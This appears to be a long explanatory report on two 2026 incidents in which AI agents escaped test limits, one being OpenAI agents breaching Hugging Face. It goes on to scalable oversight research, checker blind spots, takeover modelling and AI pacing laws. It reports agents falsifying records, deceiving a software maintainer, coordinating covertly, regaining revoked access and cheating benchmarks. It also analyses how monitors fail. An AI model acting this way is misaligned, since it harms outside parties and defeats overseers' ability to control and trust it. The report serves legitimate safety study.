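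Wijk and colleagues didn't notice Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation". The main facts have other support, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed events from their own records. The findings about why agents acted as they did depend more on the AI analysts.

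At least 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. But incident investigators rely on the same records. If agents learned to falsify them well, investigators might not be able to tell what had happened.

According to The Decoder, METR wanted an investigation like this to include the chance to run the models involved and examine their training data. The investigators could run Sol, but not the research prototype behind most of the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether its safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. On those matters, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account.

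### The UK institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a smaller case with a similar cause. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents internet access, so they didn't need to break out of anything.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent built on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible into approving it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

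Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

The behaviour began on July 25, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. About three days later, on July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. They stopped every run within an hour, a much faster response than OpenAI's. AISI's general security monitoring caught the problem, since AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself as it ran.

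AISI admitted it hadn't reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. In August, it said it was introducing tighter network controls, live monitoring that could block an agent's actions, and checks that each task could be solved as intended. Staff would also have to justify internet access each time. AISI published new results from simulated attacks on September 28. On October 1, it published an update on the security changes it had made and "the work that remains", so at least some testing went ahead before the changes were complete.

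### A major warning or a badly run test

Cotra considers the Hugging Face incident a major warning, and perhaps the last one this clear. In a personal assessment in August, she wrote that it felt more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. They might then weaken its monitoring and bring newer models into the operation, while people handed them more and more work.

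Cotra told Axios that better security alone is a "losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motives will find new vulnerabilities. She wants models that aren't motivated to cheat and common rules for AI companies.

Another interpretation is that people ran dangerous tests carelessly. OpenAI gave agents impossible problems, switched off safeguards, left its monitors off and ignored an alert. AISI gave its agents internet access. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* argues that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but that people can easily set them up to attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

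OpenAI has some evidence for this reading. In later experiments, it found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. But agents run in large numbers. If 3% of 40,000 agents would join an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 12, and it took only one agent's request for help to start the main message board in July.

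Faulty tests also can't explain all of AISI's results. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to break the rules to succeed, but in others it broke them even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI couldn't be sure whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought it was in a fictional exercise, its actions would be less worrying as evidence of its motives, but they could do just as much damage.

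The two readings are compatible. Better security would probably have prevented both incidents, and the agents would still have had a reason to look for a way around it. But the readings lead to different predictions. If companies can improve their defences faster than agents get better at breaking them, the events of July will look like a hard lesson in how to run tests. OpenAI now uses its own models to search for weaknesses, so more capable AI will help the defenders too.

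Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, and the second half may be much harder. OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and nothing suggests that they wanted to survive beyond the test. But on July 19, agents built on a different model used material that earlier agents had left to regain administrator access, so stopping the original agents hadn't fully removed the danger. Cotra's six-month forecast runs to the end of February 2027, and it would be hard to check because a successful hidden operation would go undetected.

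### How much control people lost

Both incidents were deviations, the mildest grade of loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale. Nothing in either account suggests damage near $1.4 billion, the threshold for bounded loss, and staff could stop the agents once they decided to. AISI's case is clearly a deviation. The Hugging Face incident is near the severe end of that grade, because agents evaded restrictions on and off for almost two months and entered another company's systems.

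The official definitions of losing control give different results for the Hugging Face incident, as they did for the deleted database. OpenAI couldn't "reliably direct" its agents, which arguably meets the European definition. But it had a clear path to regaining control, so the incident doesn't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale that separates behaviour in research settings from isolated incidents in real use. Both cases fall between these categories because they began in tests but reached people outside. An experiment with access to the outside world can do real damage before anyone releases the model.

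OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident "an outlier scenario" that needed an unusual combination of events. The attack may well have been an outlier, but the behaviour behind it had been seen before. The Decoder reports that in May, METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The count covers only known cases, and nobody has published how many agent runs they came from, so it can't show how common such behaviour is in AI development.

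The Hugging Face incident illustrates the sixth claim in the chain, that serious faults pass through the oversight gap into later systems. OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when agents had the unauthorised message board and internet access. When agents got good scores by improvised means, training reinforced the habit, and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs. A problem that supervisors had failed to correct in May was part of the model's behaviour by July.

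The seventh claim, that nobody stops the process in time, was only partly true. OpenAI withdrew the model, paused some of its training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August, but the agents had already broken into another company.

In both incidents, the agents were taking hacking tests and were detected because they caused unusual activity on a network or an account. An agent that left a failed run out of an experiment's results would probably not have set off either alarm.

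## Whether AI systems can supervise AI systems for us

Another AI system could read every log, which no person has time to do, and might flag the run whose result never reached the report. If AI systems can check one another reliably, better tools might close the oversight gap.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

Scalable oversight relies on tasks being easier to check than to do, so that supervisors can check work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, most people would need a while to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 works. Where checking is hard too, a second machine can point to the step most likely to be wrong, so that a person has to judge only that step.

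AI systems that help people supervise should improve along with the models they check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise. Supervision keeps up only if the critics improve at least as fast as the answers become harder to criticise.

### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. In the case of the missing run, a second, equally capable model would argue that the agent's report is wrong. It would point out that the agent opened ten result files but used nine, and the agent would reply that the tenth was unreadable. The judge, a person or a weaker model, would then only have to open one file instead of reading all the logs. Whichever side convinces the judge earns the reward, so each gains by exposing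 the other's mistakes. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Early results on debate were mixed. In 2022, short debates failed to make judges more accurate. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 had more success when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but less when everyone had the same information. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is the usual situation when a person decides whether to accept a model's answer.

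Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose the true statement out of two 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

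Weaker AI judges benefited less from debate. When the judges started without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for companies that want to automate the judging where people can't keep up with the volume.

Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against the solution. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

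The ordinary solver soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than this small gain, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

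The critic learned to fool the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of its arguments, it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long ones. Limiting it to 150 words solved this, but a critic may need more to explain a subtle flaw in an experiment. Collaboration may work better than competition. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a collaborative method led weaker judges to better answers than debate did in 10 of 12 comparisons.

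### Training a strong model from a weak supervisor

The goal of weak-to-strong training is for a stronger model to learn from a weaker supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. A small model, standing in for people, labels examples, for instance by marking which of two chatbot replies is better. A larger model, standing in for a future AI system, then trains on those labels.

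The larger model can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot from pre-training, and the labels may only need to show it what the task is. Random mistakes in the labels contain no pattern to learn, but the larger model may learn a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer reply.

The usual measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score),

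where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 65%, it has recovered a quarter of the gap. An average like this can hide the most dangerous errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that the strong model can become confidently wrong on exactly the examples its weak teacher doesn't understand.

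### Agents that research supervision

AI systems can also help invent supervision methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chatbot replies. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

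The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because they worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited the unlimited scoring by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which answer was correct. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

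Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other only on mathematics. They also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they tried only one simple way of doing so.

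In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods reduced these faults, even in models more than four times larger, and could outperform ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. But each person had at most eight hours and a single attempt, while the agents could test and revise. Some agents also cheated, for example by secretly using benchmark data in a way that an automated reviewer missed.

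In both experiments, a benchmark determined whether the agents had succeeded. When people are the weak supervisors, nobody has the correct labels needed to calculate how much of the gap a method has recovered. So agents can already speed up safety research that has a reliable score, but people still have to devise the score.

### Proofs that no person has read

Mathematics offers the best case for automated supervision. A program can check a proof written in a formal language by confirming that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean (2026), a widely used formal language, a small core program called the kernel does the checking. The kernel applies the rules without needing to understand why the proof works, so persuasive arguments can't affect its result. It can therefore check proofs from a far more capable system, including ones that no person has read.

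In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, with a formal proof in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes, anyone can check this proof by machine instead of trusting the company. GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to write and verify the formal version.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The kernel can't detect this mistake, because the proof does establish the statement. Similarly, OpenAI proved statements C and D in the official Navier–Stokes problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Only someone who reads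 those statements will know that they don't settle what happens without a force.

People also have to check a proof's axioms, the assumptions the kernel accepts without proof. In advice on AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) warned that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

These checks are much easier than reading the whole proof. But this kind of checker doesn't work for most research decisions. No formal proof can establish that an experiment is worth running, or that a model's good behaviour in a test will continue after release.

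### Shared blind spots

A company might respond to an unreliable checker by adding a second one. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each checker misses 10% of them. The first misses 100. If its mistakes are unrelated to the second's, the second catches 90 of those and only 10 faults, or 1%, get past both. But if both find the same faults difficult, many more get through:

chance that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09 × correlation between their misses

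| Correlation | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 |

AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is especially true of accurate models and models from the same developer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 using methods less affected by extreme questions. These correlations are between the sizes of numerical errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula. In this second study, errors were no more correlated within a model family than across families, so using a different developer's model may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes.

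Supervisors can try to make their checkers less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming problems into formal statements. On one set of problems, two wrong versions had the same wrong meaning 10.1% of the time when they were in the same language, compared with 5.7% when they were in different languages. On another set, the rate fell less, from 25.2% to 21.9%. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for seven-judge panels that combined different models, but didn't help panels of copies of one model.

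Checkers that work in completely different ways should help more. A simple program that counts experimental runs and a model that reads the final report, for example, probably won't miss the same faults. Researchers could test this by planting faults and comparing which ones each checker misses.

Even independent checkers may fail against something that searches for their weaknesses. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, both accepted it. Lean's developers say the two programs had unrelated bugs, but a single proof could exploit both. According to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance. Training an agent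 against two checkers creates a similar search, because it rewards the agent for finding whatever both of them miss.

### Who checks the checker

The developers fixed Lean's kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report, which shows the advantage of relying on a small program that people can examine. An AI supervisor is much harder to examine. If a second AI system checks it, a third may have to check the second, and so on.

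*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a version of this problem in which each generation of agents helps show that the next is safe. If each generation had a 95% chance of judging its successor correctly, there would be only about a 60% chance that ten successive judgments were all correct.

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied chains in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. The overall difference in ability was 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher would expect to win about 91% of the available points. Estimated success rates varied widely between tasks:

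| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of deception | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. These results come from simplified games, but a supervisor that fails about half the time in the game where it did best couldn't safely work alone.

One reply is that the chain can end in something people can check directly, such as a proof checker or a random sample of work that experts examine thoroughly. Developers could also keep the difference between generations small, which should make each check easier. But they would then need more steps to reach the same ability, and a mistake could occur at each step.

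### Tasks without a clear right answer

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI think that automated safety research could mislead people even if no agent deliberately sabotages it. They worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training agents on human approval teaches them to satisfy that judgement, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.

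One of these tasks is deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. Suppose evaluators initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Evaluators who treated the papers as independent would then badly underestimate the danger, even if every paper were correct. Agents with the same weights and training may be especially likely to share assumptions.

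Human scientists also make errors of judgement, and their fields usually correct them when later results don't fit. Bowkis and colleagues reply that with a very capable model, the result that reveals the error could be a catastrophe. Their argument is less persuasive for today's systems, since OpenAI and AISI both learned from incidents that did limited harm, but it becomes more persuasive as models become able to do irreversible damage.

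Debate and similar methods might help by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. But somebody still has to decide how much each experiment matters, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods have no good way to recombine answers that depend on one another. They suggest testing new methods on completed research that the agents haven't seen, or on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. Researchers could then check whether a method improves judgement before relying on it where nobody knows the answer.

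### The contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI

All of these methods work better if most of the AI systems involved cooperate. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a 2026 paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, models what happens when some don't. It divides the labour that builds new AI into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. The same AI system can do both kinds of work on different tasks.

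Cooperative developers, human or AI, accidentally produce some uncooperative work, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative work can also reproduce itself by influencing how companies build later systems. Monitoring works against both, and the share of misbehaviour it covers is

monitoring ÷ (monitoring + evasion).

Evasion includes deliberate hiding and the difficulty of watching larger, more complex systems. Developers then have to fix what they find.

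EleutherAI estimates that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of AI work and miss just as much, so 5% is uncooperative today. Its other estimates imply that developers have found and fixed the causes of about 28% of misbehaviour. If AI did nearly all of the development, 95 of every 100 units of AI labour would be cooperative, but about 6% of what they produced would be uncooperative, which adds 5.9 units. The 5 uncooperative units would produce another 5. Fixes would remove 28% of these 10.9 units, leaving 7.8, more than the 5 at the start. Uncooperative AI also gets better at evading monitors as its share grows. On EleutherAI's central estimates, that share eventually levels off at about 25%.

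EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. Any one of these changes would keep the pool below that line:

| Parameter | Central estimate | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | About 6% of cooperative work | Half as much |
| Self-reproduction | As effective as for cooperative work | About 30% less effective |
| Monitoring | Covers half of misbehaviour | Three times the effort |
| Fixing | Known misbehaviour halves in about four months | Six times as fast |

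Leakage and self-reproduction affect the result most. Faster fixing alone has limited value, because developers can't fix what they haven't found. Even an extremely high fixing rate would leave the pool at about 8%.

The 25% figure is not a reliable forecast. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* puts little weight on its model's predictions, partly because making self-reproduction just 3–4% more effective in the model leads to a complete takeover. The model also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can reproduce itself, when almost none of it can. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative pool would end up at around 1.5%.

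Tracking the rate of misbehaviour would help, but would not prove that things are going well. About 35% of EleutherAI's simulated futures ended well. The share rose to 60% among futures in which developers observed no more misbehaviour than today by the time AI labour matched human labour. EleutherAI therefore recommends retesting old models with new methods. Anthropic's published results already suggest that newer audits detect more misbehaviour in the same models, which gives some idea of how much the earlier audits missed. If newer audits eventually stopped finding more, developers could estimate the old model's true rate of misbehaviour, provided they had kept the model and the conditions in which it worked.

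## Whether rules and deliberate pacing can keep people in charge

A developer that finds its models misbehaving more often than expected can still slow down. The seventh claim in the chain is that nobody who could stop the process does so in time. Competition is the usual explanation for why a company might see the danger and carry on.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If they move at the same speed, each earns 10 points. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Racing is also dangerous, and each company that races costs both of them 3 points in expected damage. After subtracting the damage, they end up with these totals:

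| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 11 |
| A races | A 11, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (11 points instead of 10) or races (4 instead of 1). B has the same choice, so both race and get 4 points each, although slowing down together would have given them 10 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

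The result depends on how much damage the companies expect. If each company that races does less than 4 points of damage to itself and to its rival, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 4 and 6 points, each company does best by copying the other, so both would slow down if each trusted the other to do the same. Above 6, a company should slow down even if its rival races. Companies may underestimate the damage, because most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people outside either company.

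After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

Slowing down can also have rewards that the table leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and their rivals copy them to compete. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

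### Whether one company should stop first

Some critics think the danger is already high enough that a company should stop developing AI regardless of what its rivals do. They call this SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, without waiting for guarantees from competitors.

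The blogger Scott Alexander opposes SURA. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as most wanting governments and companies to agree on a mutual pause, and failing that, a pause among the companies that care most about safety. If both fail, he wants to keep open the option of those companies getting as far ahead as they can and using their lead to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this amounts to the same plan as people who just want their own side to win, since both groups speed up because they believe they are the good guys.

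Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

In the example, suppose the damage is 5 points for each company that races. If both race, each gets 0. If A pauses, it gets 10 if B follows and −1 if B doesn't, so pausing is worth trying if the chance that B will follow is more than about 9%. But if the damage is only 3 points, B gains by racing on, and A has little reason to expect B to follow.

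Irving also thinks a conditional pause would be hard to carry out, because the company would have to judge whether its rivals had really responded, and companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence. It may be easier to persuade a company to pause unconditionally.

### Required human approval

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks, agreed that AI systems shouldn't improve themselves without human approval. They also wanted governments to register the most powerful models and largest training runs. With a register, officials would at least know where approval was needed.

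A company can't require people to approve every step. Anthropic, for example, merges more than 30,000 code changes a day, many of which affect how it builds its next model. A company could more realistically require approval for a few large decisions, such as starting a big training run or letting a new model work on research. Those decisions are rare enough for people to study properly, but they depend on thousands of smaller ones that nobody may have checked.

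Agents also must not be able to give one another approval. If OpenAI's systems had required a credential that only a person held, the "GO" message from another agent in July would have made no difference, unless the agents had stolen the credential.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement passed 1,200 signatures within about a day. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by August 2, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

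The letter is more cautious than its title suggests. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that it asks for preparation and does not call for anyone to slow down now. It therefore leaves open who would decide when to slow down, and on what evidence. Its signers also gave up nothing by signing. But companies may be willing to slow down if they trust their rivals to do the same, and in that case the letter helps by showing each company that senior people at the others want that option.

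### Amodei's proposal for outside testing

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

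His November essay proposed a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains who would do what:

| Part of the law | What it would require | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally | Regulators or independent evaluators receive the sensitive details |
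| Testing and auditing | Tests for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get access like that of employees | The evaluators, who work inside the company |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model helps to improve its successors | A qualified agency, which could extend the wait |
| Pacing | Companies can't go beyond set levels of capability without matching safeguards | A qualified agency |

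The government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh calls this power close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Unlike release rules, it would cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The main weakness is that a model could pass the tests by behaving well when it detects signs of testing, so a licensed tester could approve an unsafe model in good faith. The agency would also need staff who understand the newest models, and AI companies can pay such people far more than a government can. If the agency fell behind, it would have to delay safe models or approve models without enough checking.

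On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan would require companies to show that their safeguards work before each further step. Parekh notes that the plan includes no waiting period, no role for government and no means of enforcement. In the two-company example, each company could still gain by breaking the agreement.

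### How much time a wait would buy

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. People and older models could continue the research, so a 90-day wait would not delay the next model by a full 90 days.

If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, and the wait ends before the next model is ready, then

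delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/s).

If a company waits 90 days before using a model that doubles the speed of its research, it does 90 days' worth of work at the old speed instead of 180. It then needs 45 days with the new model to make up the difference. If the model makes research only 25% faster, the delay is 18 days.

The wait matters more if AI can build its successor very quickly. If only the newest model can build the next one, and doing so takes almost no time, the wait determines how many generations a company can produce in a year.

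| Wait | Delay if the new model doubles research speed | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 4 |

A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow today's research only a little but would prevent the most extreme acceleration. This fits Amodei's stated aim of stopping AI from improving itself without human involvement.

The wait of 60 to 90 days is also about as long as the recent gap between OpenAI's models. The company was using GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and had GPT-6 Astra by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. At that rate, the wait would keep each model from doing much work on its immediate successor. However, some of the steps between these models might be too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of a few large ones. It might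 also use a model for research before its training officially ended.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors, who had been able to buy the company's shares since earlier that month. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

Häggström calculates that if today's models are six generations away from ones that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would gain at most 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. On the same generous assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's standard, the longer waits may be barely enough, and the 14-day waits are far too short.

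Anthropic has made larger sacrifices elsewhere. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. According to Parekh, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September. Both companies have therefore slowed down somewhat without a law requiring it, which the simple payoff table would not predict, but neither has shown that it would accept falling well behind.

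### Checking that a company has slowed down

A company could agree to pause development and secretly continue it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verification and compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, including METR, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

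A pause in large training runs is probably the easiest kind to check, since these runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A ban on using a model to improve its successors is harder to check. An agent that speeds up a company's experiments may help both safety and capabilities researchers, and the code could be the same, so an evaluator would need to know what each job was for.

Weak checking makes penalties less effective. In the original two-company example, if the expected penalty for racing is more than 3 points, each company does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. A penalty of 4 is enough if evaluators catch every violation, but it has to be more than 6 if they catch half.

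Verification is hardest between countries. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian governments to build advanced AI first. He supports trying to coordinate with China but acknowledges that confirming compliance would be difficult, and he wants to keep export restrictions on advanced chips. He says some forms of coordination even among American companies would raise legal problems and need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

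### What the law already requires

American states have passed the main laws that apply specifically to developers of the most advanced models. The payments news site The Paypers describes the rules in California and New York in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers those in Illinois in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In effect from | Main duties |
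|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws mostly require companies to write down their own safety rules and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. None of them imposes a waiting period or limits how much of its research a company may automate. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act doesn't make up for this, because it doesn't cover the agents that AI companies use to build AI.

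New York's publishing and reporting duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue and much less than it might expect to gain from getting ahead of competitors. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost more. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every AI law.

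Reporting deadlines also can't help until a company knows about an incident. OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, which would have met either state's deadline if the breach had counted as a reportable incident. But by then the attack had been over for a week. Illinois's audits could do more about this kind of failure if auditors check whether a company's monitoring is running and don't just read the policy that describes it.

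A federal law might strengthen or override these rules. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. President Trump has tried to curtail state AI laws. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the new Congress, in which their party will control both houses, but the bill would normally need Trump's signature.

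### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

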